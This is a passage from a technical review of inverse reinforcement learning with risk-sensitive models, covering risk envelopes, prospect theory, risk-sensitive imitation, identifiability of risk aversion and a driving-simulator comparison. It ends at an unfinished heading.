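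For longer drives they therefore use the soft recursion with a coherent risk measure, and fit it by maximum likelihood. This requires a description of the envelope with a fixed number of parameters. They choose a set of directions a_j in advance and let the data determine how far the envelope extends in each:

a_j · v ≤ b_j − r_j

Here b_j is the largest value that any probability distribution allows, so r_j = 0 imposes no limit, and a larger r_j cuts off more. They call the method semi-parametric because, with enough directions, it can represent any envelope with flat sides.

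The driving study used eight directions, which amount to an upper and a lower limit on the probability of each of the leader's four manoeuvres. These limits can represent both the expectation and CVaR exactly. For the expectation, both limits equal the true probability, while CVaR needs only the upper limits. But the limits can't separately restrict the combined probability of two manoeuvres, as some coherent risk measures require.

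The Boltzmann policy also needs a finite list of control sequences. In the driving study, each driver's list has 15 sequences of 1.5 seconds for the first stage of the plan and 5 for the second. Singh and colleagues replace each observed sequence with the nearest one on the list. With four manoeuvres at each stage, a two-stage plan has 15 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 1,200 possible outcomes. Scoring one decision requires solving 315 small linear programs.

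The cost of this simplification is that the modelled driver commits to a whole sequence and can no longer react within a stage.

### Gradients from linear programs

The likelihood depends on the cost weights and on the limits r_j, and the observer improves the estimates of both by following its gradient. Linear programming supplies most of this gradient without extra computation, because the solver also returns a dual variable for each constraint, which is the rate at which the optimum would rise if the constraint were loosened.

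Suppose the earlier driver, with costs of (0, 10, 2), stays close on 20% of drives, and the observer currently estimates that the upper limit on the probability of braking is 0.5. Staying close then scores 5, and at β = 1 the model predicts that the driver stays close on only 4.7% of drives. The dual variable for the limit is 10, so lowering the limit by 0.01 lowers the score by 0.1. The derivative of the score with respect to the braking cost is 0.5, the worst-case probability of braking.

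The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the score is the predicted frequency minus the observed frequency, or −0.153, so lowering the score improves the fit. Lowering the limit to 0.339 reduces the score to 3.39, where the model predicts the observed 20%. Keeping the limit at 0.5 and lowering the braking cost to 6.77 fits equally well, so we can't tell from one kind of choice which of the two values was wrong.

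In a longer problem, the procedure computes the derivatives and the soft values together, working backwards through the stages. The derivative at each stage includes the derivatives at the next, averaged first over the Boltzmann policy and then over the worst-case distribution of disturbances. After each step, the procedure adjusts the limits so that at least one distribution satisfies them all, and keeps the weights non-negative and summing to 1.

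Unlike the half-space method, this method can tolerate a driver's mistakes, but Singh and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks the half-space method's guarantees. The true envelope may not lie inside the fitted one, and the predictions aren't guaranteed to converge. The likelihood is also non-convex, with kinks wherever a linear program has more than one solution. Singh and colleagues handle the kinks by applying a shift of 0.01 to any limit that has no effect and by slightly changing the costs when two solutions tie.

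Another departure appears only in their appendix. For numerical stability, they replaced the softmin in their experiments with the Boltzmann-weighted average, which can make a state look better when one of its actions gets worse. They also state that the gradient of this average has the same form as the softmin's, an average of the actions' gradients, but this omits the effect of the scores on the averaging weights. With scores of 0 and 2 and β = 1, their formula gives a derivative of 0.12 with respect to the second score, but the correct value is −0.09. If their software used the stated formula, the search sometimes moved in the wrong direction, and the fitted values may not even be local maxima of the likelihood.

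### Fitting a family from behavioural economics

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, start from a family of risk measures that psychologists and economists use to describe people. In terms of costs, the score of a gamble Z is the number s that solves

E[ ℓ(Z − s) ] = 0

where ℓ is an increasing function with ℓ(0) = 0. An outcome counts as a loss if it costs more than the score and as a gain if it costs less. The function ℓ determines how heavily each counts.

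Suppose losses count k times as much as gains of the same size. For the gamble of staying close, the equation is 0.1 × k(10 − s) = 0.9s, so s = k / (0.9 + 0.1k). At k = 1, s equals the expected cost of 1, and at k = 5 it is 3.57. Replacing this weighting with ℓ(y) = exp(ηy) − 1 gives entropic risk.

Ratliff and Mazumdar mainly use the function from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses. The function has four parameters, a power and a weight for gains and a power and a weight for losses. In experiments on single decisions, people typically have powers below 1, which makes them cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses.

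Some prospect-theory versions of the 2017 paper's risk measures aren't convex, although the paper presents them as convex. With both powers at 0.5 and equal weights, one stretch of road behind the leader scores 0.12, while two independent stretches score 0.54, more than twice as much. This violates subadditivity, and because the measure is positively homogeneous, it can't be convex either. The wider family is still useful because it can describe a risk-seeking driver, such as one who gives a score of 0.12 to a gamble with an expected cost of 1, which is impossible with an envelope that contains the true probabilities.

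Without risk aversion, the model reduces to the Boltzmann-rational policy, which assumes perfect choices at later stages. The risk-neutral benchmark uses the soft recursion instead, so comparing the model with it would mix this difference with the effect of risk.

To fit the parameters, Ratliff and Mazumdar differentiate the equation that defines the score. In the example, the derivative of the score with respect to k is 0.46 at k = 5. In a longer problem, the derivative at each state depends on the derivatives at the next states. They prove that repeated updating finds the solution for almost all parameter values if ℓ is smooth enough. The prospect-theory function is too steep near zero when a power is below 1, so they also use a smoothed version. The method is slow for large problems because each step of the search must solve for the scores and their derivatives again.

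Their tests used simulated agents with known rewards and β, so only the risk parameters were unknown. In a grid world where 7% of moves went in an unintended direction, they recorded 1,000 paths from each of several agents. They then measured the total variation distance between the true and fitted policies, which is 0 when the action probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no overlap.

| Function in both the agent and the model | Average distance, across five kinds of behaviour |
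|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 0.015 to 0.047 |
| Smoothed prospect theory | 0.010 to 0.013 |
| Entropic | 0.0003 to 0.0022 |

The entropic model did best partly because it has only one parameter to estimate. When the agent followed prospect theory and the observer fitted entropic risk to 10,000 paths, the distance rose to 0.054, compared with 0.015 when the observer fitted prospect theory. The wrong model still reproduced the agent's most likely path, so predicting that path correctly is weak evidence that an observer has the right risk measure.

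The other test models passengers who decide every three minutes whether to take a ride or wait for a lower price. Ratliff and Mazumdar estimated the price changes and travel times from Uber data for Washington, D.C., but simulated the passengers. A price in the highest band, for example, has a 55% chance of still being there three minutes later. The fitted policies were again close to the true ones, with average distances of 0.013 or less. But the text and a figure caption disagree about whether risk-averse passengers are more or less likely to take the ride, so the test provides little evidence of how risk aversion would appear in real passengers' behavior.

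The journal version of *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2019) leaves out the ride-sharing test and lists the convergence of the fitting procedure as an open question. The procedure's loss isn't convex, so Ratliff and Mazumdar started each grid-world search from five random points and kept the best result.

### Imitating the expert's bad outcomes

An observer who only wants to imitate the expert may not need to recover the costs. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, trains two neural networks against each other. The first learns a cost function that gives the expert a lower average cost than the imitator, and the second adjusts the imitator's policy to close the gap. After training, the imitator visits each state and action about as often as the expert does, so their average costs match.

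As with feature matching, the worst outcomes may still differ. Suppose the expert never crashes, while the imitator crashes on 1% of trips at a cost of 100. Their average costs differ by 1, but their CVaRs at level 0.05 differ by 20. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2018) proves more generally that when the expert's and imitator's visit frequencies differ by δ, their CVaRs at level α can differ by δ/α or more.

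One method compares the expert and the imitator by the mean plus λ times the CVaR of the total cost. An adversary searches for a cost function that gives the imitator a worse combined score than the expert, and the imitator tries to remove the difference while keeping its causal entropy high. An earlier method, risk-averse imitation learning, compared the imitator's combined score with only the expert's mean, so it ignored how much risk the expert took.

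Lacotte and colleagues tested the method on four simulated control tasks. The tasks are normally deterministic, so the team added noise to the actions in two and to the costs in the other two. The table gives the combined score at α = 0.3, with 95% intervals, for the last 100 policies from each of ten runs. Lower scores are better.

| Task | Expert | Ordinary adversarial imitation | Risk-averse imitation | Risk-sensitive adversarial imitation |
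|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | −479 | −350 ± 31 | −398 ± 11 | −425 ± 11 |
| Pendulum | 362 | 1,656 ± 63 | 1,973 ± 106 | 1,616 ± 109 |
| Hopper | −6,375 | −5,673 ± 202 | −5,895 ± 231 | −5,882 ± 209 |
| Walker | −7,973 | −6,809 ± 269 | −7,194 ± 251 | −7,226 ± 239 |

The new method is clearly better than the other two only on CartPole. The differences look larger when Lacotte and colleagues average only the ten best policies of each run, but they selected those policies using the same score they reported.

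The method also needs a lot of data, because only the worst trajectories carry information about the tail. Lacotte and colleagues used 100 expert trajectories, whereas Ho and Ermon used 1 to 20.

More basically, the method imitates the expert without estimating how risk-averse the expert is, because the observer sets α in advance and tries a few values of λ. Unlike the soft recursion, it also applies CVaR to the total cost of a trajectory, including variation from the policy's own random choices.

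### Matching whole distributions

A reward can itself be random. An animal that returns to the same feeding place may find a lot of food one day and none the next. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) try to infer the distribution of the reward for each state and action from recorded behaviour alone.

Instead of comparing average costs, they use first-order stochastic dominance. One gamble dominates another if, for every threshold z, its cost is no more likely to exceed z. Their loss adds up the violations of this condition:

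∫ max( P(expert's cost > z) − P(imitator's cost > z), 0 ) dz

Suppose the expert always hangs back, at a cost of 2, while the imitator always stays close. For any threshold between 0 and 2, the expert's probability of exceeding it is 0.9 higher than the imitator's, so the loss is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. For thresholds between 2 and 10, the imitator is more likely to exceed them, but the loss doesn't subtract anything for this. The difference in average cost does, so it is only 1.

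Raising the braking cost from 10 to 100 would explain a cautious expert's behavior, but it leaves the loss at 1.8. The observer can reduce the loss only by lowering the cost of hanging back or raising the cost of uneventful following. Dominance requires that everyone who prefers lower costs would agree with the expert's choice, and this usually isn't true of a cautious choice.

The expert's attitude to risk enters through the other half of the algorithm, which updates the imitator's Boltzmann policy. The policy's scores use a fixed risk measure, normally CVaR at 0.05. Wu and colleagues prove that, with an exact policy update and a nested risk measure, the algorithm approaches a point where the gradient of the reward loss is zero. In practice, they apply the risk measure to an estimated distribution of the total return.

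In a small grid world, a simulated risk-averse agent could go to a goal with a reliable reward or one with a variable reward. It chose the reliable goal in nine of ten recorded episodes. Wu and colleagues' method identified both goals as valuable and correctly found that the second goal's reward varied, while a Bayesian method that matches averages missed the variability. But ten paths don't show how much a reward varies. An agent might avoid a goal because its reward is unpredictable or because it is worth less, and the assumed risk measure and prior help distinguish these explanations. Wu and colleagues say their method finds a reward distribution compatible with the observed paths, but they don't claim it is the only one.

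They also applied the method to 159 recordings of freely moving mice, using the animals' dopamine levels as a stand-in for reward. The average inferred rewards correlated with average dopamine at about 0.3, a higher correlation than for rewards without randomness. The result supports the idea of random rewards, but it doesn't show whether the mice were risk-averse.

The largest test used three simulated robots that risked a penalty for running too fast or leaning too far. Wu and colleagues trained risk-averse experts with CVaR and gave each method ten trajectories. Their method came within about 3% of the expert's score on all three robots. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, it scored 3,469 against the expert's 3,540. Directly copying the expert's actions scored 2,828, and ValueDICE, a risk-neutral method, scored 1,259.

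Much of the advantage seems to come from the dominance loss. In a separate HalfCheetah test, Wu and colleagues rescaled the results so that their full method scored 1 and the worst variant scored 0. Replacing only the dominance loss with a comparison of averages reduced the score to 0.22.

In the main robot tests, the expert and the imitator both used CVaR, so the imitator began with the right kind of risk measure. Wu and colleagues found that other measures also worked if they weren't too far from the expert's preferences, but left learning the risk measure from the demonstrations to future work.

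## Can risk aversion be told apart from different costs, beliefs or noise?

An observer who sees only one kind of choice can't separate risk aversion from unusual costs or mistaken beliefs, however many times they see it. For example, suppose three drivers, all with β = 1, are behind the erratic leader. The first uses CVaR at 0.2 and has the usual costs of (0, 10, 2). The second is risk-neutral but has a braking cost of 50. The third is risk-neutral and has the usual costs, but believes the leader brakes half the time. All three assign a cost of 5 to staying close and 2 to hanging back, so each stays close with probability 0.047.

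The drivers behave differently on a road where the leader brakes with probability 0.3 and hanging back costs 12. The table assumes that the driver with the mistaken belief still holds it on this road. It also includes a driver who uses entropic risk with η = 0.44, which gives the same score of 5 on the original road.

| Driver | Score for staying close, braking 0.1 | Braking 0.15 | Braking 0.3 | Probability of staying close on the new road |
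|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 0.2 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 0.881 |
| Risk-neutral, braking cost 50 | 5 | 7.5 | 15 | 0.047 |
| Risk-neutral, believes 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.999 |
| Entropic, η = 0.44 | 5 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 0.991 |

The braking probability has to rise above 0.2 before the CVaR driver and the driver with the high braking cost have different scores. Up to that point, CVaR at 0.2 multiplies the probability by five, which has the same effect as multiplying the cost by five, so a change to 0.15 would leave the scores equal. Above 0.2, the multiplied probability has reached 1 and can't rise further. The cost of hanging back has to change too. If it were still 2, both drivers would stay close on fewer than one drive in a thousand, and the observer would need a huge number of recordings to see a difference. A cost of 12 lies between their scores of 10 and 15, so the CVaR driver prefers to stay close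 and the other driver prefers to hang back.

An observer who assumes risk neutrality can check whether the inferred braking cost changes with the probability that the leader brakes. For the CVaR driver, the inferred cost is 50 when that probability is 0.1, 33 at 0.3 and 20 at 0.5, whereas a real cost of 50 would stay at 50. A falling cost therefore rules out the high-cost explanation, but it doesn't establish risk aversion, because the inferred cost also falls for the driver with the fixed belief, from 50 to 17 to 10.

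If the observer lists only two actions, noise alone can't explain the original behaviour. Staying close is the better action for a risk-neutral driver with the usual costs, so lowering β reduces its probability from 0.731 towards 0.5 but never below. If hanging back is again split by lane, the probability can fall below 0.5, and a risk-neutral driver with β = 0.1 stays close with probability 0.356.

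Noise can also hide how risk-averse a driver is. Someone who stays close on 30% of drives might use CVaR at 0.2 with β = 0.28, or CVaR at 0.4 with β = 1.7. If the observer knows the braking cost, varying the cost of hanging back will distinguish the two. A driver chooses each action half the time when hanging back costs the same as the score for staying close, which is 5 for CVaR at 0.2 and 2.5 for CVaR at 0.4. The observer can infer the score from where this switching point falls, and β from how sharply the driver's choices change around it.

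### When does CVaR stop looking like a mistaken belief?

A fixed belief of 0.5 is easy to detect by changing how often the leader brakes. But a risk-neutral driver who always multiplies the probability of braking by five, up to a maximum of 1, would match the CVaR driver in every row of such an experiment. Doubling the braking cost wouldn't help, since it would double both scores. (It would expose the entropic driver, whose score would rise from 5 to 14.8.)

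The two drivers match only while the leader braking is the most costly outcome. Suppose the driver can also change lanes early, which costs 4 in wasted effort if the leader carries on and nothing if the leader brakes. The leader now carries on in all of the worst fifth of outcomes, so CVaR at 0.2 scores the lane change at 4. The driver who believes that the leader brakes half the time scores it at 2. If the only alternative is to hang back at a cost of 2, the CVaR driver changes lanes with probability 0.119 and the driver with the different belief does so with probability 0.5.

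Beliefs alone could explain the CVaR driver only if this driver expected braking half the time when following closely and never when changing lanes. Separating CVaR from a belief therefore requires risky actions that go wrong in different events. Staying close and hanging back don't meet this requirement, because the leader's behaviour affects only one of the two actions. In a longer problem, a change later in the drive can also reverse which outcome is worse, even if the immediate costs stay the same.

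### Which changes in cost leave behaviour the same?

Many cost functions fit the expert's behavior even when the risk measure is known. Skalse and Abate proved that, in the risk-neutral causal-entropy model, two reward functions give the same policy exactly when they differ by a combination of potential shaping and redistribution. Of these two changes, only potential shaping also preserves the policy in the risk-sensitive model.

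Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, assigns any number Φ(x) to each state, with Φ = 0 after the last stage, and replaces the cost by

c(x, u, w) + Φ(x) − Φ(x′)

Each stage subtracts a number that the next stage adds back, so the total cost of a drive changes only by Φ at the starting state. To see what happens under a risk measure, suppose that the new soft value is V(x) + Φ(x). The new score of an action is then

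ρ( c + Φ(x) − Φ(x′) + V(x′) + Φ(x′) ) = ρ( c + V(x′) ) + Φ(x)

The terms in Φ(x′) cancel inside ρ for each disturbance, and Φ(x) moves outside because ρ is translation invariant. Every score at x rises by Φ(x), so the soft value also rises by Φ(x), as assumed, and the policy stays the same. The argument uses only the translation invariance of ρ, so it holds for both CVaR and entropic risk.

Redistribution changes the costs of individual outcomes while keeping each action's expected cost the same. A risk-neutral driver stays close with probability 0.731 whether the costs are (0, 10, 2) or (1, 1, 2). A driver who uses CVaR at 0.2 stays close with probability 0.047 under the first set and 0.731 under the second.

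The two changes can look alike. In the earlier two-stage drive, the leader brakes with probability 0.1 and the driver must then choose between two responses that each cost 8. Applying the cost of 8 when the leader brakes, and making both responses cost nothing, is potential shaping. The CVaR driver still stays close with probability 0.161. Applying the average cost of 0.8 every time the driver stays close, whether or not the leader brakes, is shaping followed by redistribution. The risk-neutral probability is still 0.781, but the CVaR probability rises to 0.769 because staying close no longer carries the risk of a large cost. Skalse and Abate note that researchers commonly define rewards for a state and action alone, averaging over the next state. This is harmless in the risk-neutral model as long as the environment stays the same, but it can remove the risk that a risk-averse expert is avoiding.

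Costs defined this way can also fit too much. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, use a result from Cao and colleagues' work on identifiability. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any value function at all. Exactly one reward for each state and action makes that policy optimal with that value function. The construction extends to any translation-invariant risk measure if we set

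c(x, u) = V(x) − log π(u | x) − ρ( V(x′) )

The score c(x, u) + ρ(V(x′)) is then V(x) − log π(u | x), and substituting this into the soft recursion recovers V and π. An observer who can choose a separate cost for every state and action can therefore reproduce any such policy exactly in a single environment, whatever ρ is. This means a perfect fit of the risk-neutral model would not be evidence that the expert is risk-neutral.

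Shehab and colleagues narrow the set of rewards with assumptions about their structure, for example that they depend on only a few features or seldom change over time. A general preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Skalse and Abate describe a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann on learning a reward and a behavioural model together from a single stream of data. If the learner chooses the jointly simplest pair, the solutions will always include some degenerate pairs.

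Reproducing an expert's policy also doesn't guarantee reproducing the expert's preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, found that most risk-sensitive objectives can't be expressed as ordinary rewards that depend only on the current step. An adjusted cost may copy what a cautious driver does on one road, but it will usually misrepresent how that driver would rank the alternatives.

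### How noise blurs a risk parameter

With Boltzmann noise, a more risk-averse driver isn't always less likely to choose the riskier option. Suppose option A costs 10, 8 or 0 with probabilities 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, while option B costs 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 4. Both cost 4.6 on average, but A is riskier because it replaces the cost of 4 with an even gamble between 8 and 0.

| α | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of choosing A |
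|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.67 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 0.119 |
| 0.55 | 8.36 | 5.09 | 0.037 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 7 | 0.119 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |

At α = 0.1, only the worst tenth of outcomes counts, and in that tenth the options are identical. A driver who chooses A half the time could therefore be risk-neutral or extremely cautious, and one who chooses it 12% of the time could have an α of 0.67 or 0.2. More recordings of this choice won't show which value is right. Entropic risk has the same problem, because the probability of choosing A falls to about 0.21 near η = 0.36 and then rises back towards 0.5.

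Economists have found a more severe version of this problem in their own models. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2018) studies the common practice of adding random noise to expected utility. Its main example, also in the 2015 working paper, compares a sure $5 with a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. It uses a standard family of utility functions in which a single number measures risk aversion. People whose risk aversion is below 0.19 prefer the gamble. Above that level, the model's probability of choosing the gamble falls to 0.22 at a risk aversion of 0.75, but then rises to 0.33 at a risk aversion of 2.

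This happens because the utilities of both options shrink towards zero as risk aversion grows, so noise of a fixed size eventually outweighs the difference between them. Apesteguia and Ballester proved that the defect occurs for both standard families of utility functions and for every pair of gambles that risk aversion can rank, provided neither gamble is better for everyone. The fitted risk aversion then has a ceiling, however cautious the person is. In data from 253 experimental subjects, the usual model estimated an average risk aversion of 0.66, while a model without the defect estimated 0.75. For the most cautious subjects, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87.

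The soft recursion avoids the worst form of this problem because its noise acts on scores measured in units of cost. When one option has a certain cost, as hanging back does, greater risk aversion raises the gamble's score without changing the other score, so the probability of gambling can only fall. The problem still occurs when both options are risky.

Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, argue that the problem in such cases is the choice of gambles. Someone who cares almost entirely about the worst outcome is nearly indifferent between A and B, so a good model should predict nearly random choices. They propose a weaker requirement, under which the probability of choosing the riskier option must fall as risk aversion rises only if the risk premium also rises. This premium is the sure amount that would make the person indifferent between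 the options. Noise added to entropic scores meets this requirement, and within expected utility theory it is essentially the only model with noise on sure equivalents that does.

Their argument can also guide the design of experiments. A choice between a gamble and a sure amount is suitable, and under entropic risk so is a choice between two-outcome gambles with the same probabilities. Such pairs are also suitable for CVaR when one gamble has both the worse bad outcome and the better good one, since lowering α moves weight to the bad outcome in both. An experimenter can therefore avoid pairs like A and B, but someone observing ordinary driving can't choose which options the drivers face.

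Apesteguia and Ballester prefer to put the noise on the risk parameter. For CVaR, the driver would draw a new α for each decision and then choose the best option under that α. The probability of choosing the riskier option then always falls as risk aversion rises, but the model can't account for some ordinary mistakes. Every α between 0.1 and 1 favours B, so a driver whose draws all fall in that range would never choose A, and choosing A even once by mistake would contradict the model. The model also drops the Boltzmann policy, so it is hard to compare with the risk-neutral benchmark.

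The noise level also matters when people differ. Keffert and Schweizer reanalysed the same experimental data and estimated a risk parameter for each person. When they modelled noise on expected utility, assuming that everyone was equally noisy gave estimates in a narrow range, but estimating each person's noise separately gave very different results. When they modelled noise on sure equivalents, the two approaches largely agreed. This favours a score in units of cost, as in the soft recursion.

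### What can several environments settle?

Demonstrations from one environment don't identify an expert's risk attitude, even when the observer knows the costs and the expert never makes mistakes. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) assumes that the expert maximises the expected utility of the total reward. The observer knows the reward and has to infer the utility function, whose curvature represents the attitude to risk.

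Suppose a total cost of 2 has a disutility of 1 and a cost of 10 has a disutility of 20. The driver hangs back, at a cost of 2, because staying close has an expected disutility of 2. If hanging back cost 4 instead, the driver would still do it only if the disutility of 4 were below 2. We can't infer that disutility from the original choices because they don't depend on it. Lazzati and Metelli prove that utilities that fit one environment equally well can lead to entirely different best policies when either the dynamics or the rewards change. Imitation can fail even in the original environment, since a policy that is almost optimal under one fitting utility may be far from optimal under another.

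Lazzati and Metelli also prove that the utility becomes unique if the observer sees all the expert's optimal policies under every possible combination of dynamics and rewards. So varying the environment can identify the utility in principle, but nobody could carry out the whole experiment, and the theorem doesn't establish how few environments would be enough. It also assumes the reward is known. They leave the case where both the reward and the utility are unknown to later work.

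Risk aversion may also be confused with memory of past earnings. A person with nothing in hand may prefer a sure €50 to a gamble between €150 and nothing, but take the gamble after winning €1,000. The soft recursion can't represent this change unless the state includes past earnings. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a five-step task with various amounts already earned, and 10 gave answers that depended on the amount. This suggests that past earnings matter, but the sample is small, and inconsistent answers could look like the same effect.

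If the observer can choose the environments, it makes sense to choose informative ones. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, treat both the costs and the risk measure as unknown. Their risk measures are weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. The observer starts with a finite list of candidates, each a cost function paired with a risk measure, and asks the expert to act in a series of environments. The central theorems show that, under technical conditions, any two different candidates lead to different choices in some environment.

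The road with a braking probability of 0.3 is a question of this kind. Suppose the candidates are the CVaR driver and the risk-neutral driver with a braking cost of 50, and the person stays close. Staying close is the best action for the CVaR candidate. For the risk-neutral candidate, it scores 15 and hanging back scores 12, where lower is better, so the regret is 3. Cheng and colleagues reduce each candidate's weight exponentially with its regret, so at a learning rate of 1 this answer multiplies the risk-neutral candidate's weight by exp(−3), or about 0.05. One mistaken answer therefore lowers the true candidate's weight without eliminating it.

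They prove that the weights settle on the true candidate as the number of randomly chosen environments grows. In simulations, the weights settled much faster with questions designed to separate the remaining candidates than with random ones. The version for long decision problems also identifies the discount factor if the expert uses nested risk. But the proofs require the true candidate to be on the list and the expert to act optimally. The proofs also assume that the expert believes the stated probabilities, so the method doesn't test for the mistaken beliefs that can resemble CVaR.

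### How much damage does the wrong model do?

An observer who can't identify the risk measure may assume risk neutrality and accept some error. Skalse and Abate's theorems on misspecification suggest that the error can be large. The theorems establish when a wrong behavioural model still leads to costs that rank all policies in the right order. For the causal-entropy model, this is guaranteed only if the weight on entropy, equivalent to 1/β, is the only thing wrong with the model. An incorrect β only rescales the costs, but any other departure can change the ranking. Skalse and Abate leave the analysis of risk-averse models to future work, but their condition already excludes a risk-sensitive expert whenever the risk measure changes the policy. With the usual costs, for example, an observer who assumes risk neutrality sees the CVaR driver hang back and concludes that hanging back has the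 lower average cost, when it has the higher one.

Skalse and Abate also show that small errors in the assumed probabilities can be serious. Suppose a risk-neutral driver with the usual costs stays close 73.1% of the time, and the observer thinks the leader brakes with probability 0.11 instead of 0.1. Costs of (−100, 818, 2) fit this behaviour perfectly, because staying close has an average cost of 1 under the observer's probabilities. Under the true probabilities, its average cost would be −8.2. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between the inferred and true rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where a small distance guarantees that acting on the wrong reward does little harm. However small the mistake in the probabilities, it is impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5.

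This worst case relies on giving every outcome its own unrestricted cost. If the observer knows that uneventful following costs 0, the same mistake changes the inferred braking cost only from 10 to 9.1. CVaR causes a larger error. On the original road, it acts like a belief of 0.5 instead of 0.1, and the inferred cost is 50 even with that restriction. Skalse and Abate also cite a 2021 study by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, which found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward but that more accurate models reduce them. A better approximation to the expert's risk attitude may therefore still reduce the error, although the theorems don't guarantee it.

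Skalse and Abate also show that no continuous behavioural model is safe against arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the proof depends on experts who are nearly indifferent between outcomes. If the scores of two actions differ by 0.01, the driver chooses the better one 50.25% of the time, and a tiny error in that frequency can reverse the inferred preference. They suggest excluding rewards this close to zero.

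When several explanations remain, an observer can calculate how much the ambiguity matters for a particular purpose. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case error across all the rewards that fit the observed behavior. Their framework covers unknown rewards, but the same calculation works for the three drivers at the start of this section. On the original road, the prediction is 0.047 for all three, so the ambiguity is harmless. On the new road, the predictions range from 0.047 to 0.999. The single prediction with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, 0.52, which matches none of the three drivers and could be wrong by 0.48.

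## What happened when the two models were compared on people?

In the most direct comparison, Singh and colleagues fitted both models to recordings of ten people in a driving simulator. The risk-sensitive model predicted each driver's distance from the car in front more accurately, by 2.6% to 22.0%. Most other experiments compared simpler versions of the two models. Some are still useful because the experimenters told people the costs, which makes it less likely that unmeasured costs explain a person's caution.

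### Following an erratic leader

Each participant used a steering wheel and pedals to drive behind a simulated leader. Singh and colleagues told them to follow it as closely as possible, both along the road and sideways, while staying behind it and avoiding a collision. Every 1.5 seconds the leader carried on, sped up or slowed down, with probability 0.3 each, or changed lanes, with probability 0.1. Participants knew the possible manoeuvres and their timing, and that their own driving didn't affect the leader, but they didn't know the probabilities.

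After about a minute of practice, each participant drove for one minute to provide training data and another minute to provide test data. The leader's manoeuvres in these two phases were the same for everyone. Each phase contained about 40 manoeuvres, so the leader would be expected to slow down about 12 times and change lanes about 4 times.

From the training data, Singh and colleagues estimated six cost weights and eight limits on the risk envelope for each driver. They chose the six cost features by hand:

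- being less than 2.5 metres behind the leader, which is roughly where the cars touch
- being more than 2.5 metres behind it
- driving at a different speed from the leader
- changing acceleration abruptly
- being to one side of the leader
- leaving the road

The modelled driver plans with the lists of 15 and 5 control sequences described earlier. Each sequence starts 0.7 seconds before the leader's next manoeuvre, so the driver has to choose it before knowing what the leader will do.

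### The benchmark and the error measure

Singh and colleagues built the risk-neutral benchmark by replacing the risk measure at both stages with the expected cost under the leader's true probabilities. They kept the Boltzmann policy and the two-stage plan. They describe the result as the standard maximum-entropy model, although their experiments used a Boltzmann-weighted average instead of the softmin. The benchmark consistently did better with two stages than with one, so they report only the two-stage comparison.

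The researchers divided each test drive into 51 segments of 1.5 seconds, slightly more than a minute altogether. In each segment, a fitted model gives a probability to each control sequence. For each sequence, they compared the predicted and actual distances to the leader every 0.1 seconds, squared the differences, added them up and took the square root. The model's error is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probabilities. A sequence whose predicted distance is always off by 1 metre scores about 4.

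This measure penalises a model for spreading its probability across different predictions. If a model gives half its probability to a gap that is 1 metre too wide and half to one that is 1 metre too narrow, its average prediction is exactly right, but its error is still about 4.

The table shows the average percentage by which the risk-sensitive model reduced the benchmark's error. Negative numbers mean that the benchmark did better.

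| Participant | Distance to leader | Relative forward speed | Sideways position | Sideways speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 12.7 | 10.7 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 23.1 | 22.2 | 22.9 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | −2.7 | −3.0 |
| 4 | 2.6 | −0.3 | 12.0 | 13.7 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| 7 | 3.9 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| 8 | 9.7 | 10.5 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 18.6 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 14.9 |
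| 10 | 10.1 | 10.4 | 21.4 | 22.5 |
| Mean | 10.6 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 9.8 |

The risk-sensitive model did better on distance for all ten drivers. If the two models were equally good and the drivers were independent, that would happen in only about one in a thousand experiments. The drivers weren't fully independent, because they all followed the same sequence of manoeuvres, but the result is still unlikely to be chance.

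Singh and colleagues found the clearest improvements in participants 2, 5, 6 and 9, whom they inferred to be more averse to risk or to unknown probabilities. They say the two models performed comparably on sideways movement, where errors were only 0.19 to 0.42 metres, because the main danger came from the leader's changes of speed.

The percentages don't fit this explanation very well. The sideways improvements are on average about as large as the forward ones. Participant 4, whom Singh and colleagues classify as risk-neutral, had sideways improvements of 12.0% and 13.7%, and participant 10 had larger improvements sideways than forwards. Some of the gain may therefore be unrelated to fear of a collision. The eight limits on the envelope also let the model learn, for example, that a driver expected more lane changes than occurred.

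### Three of the drivers

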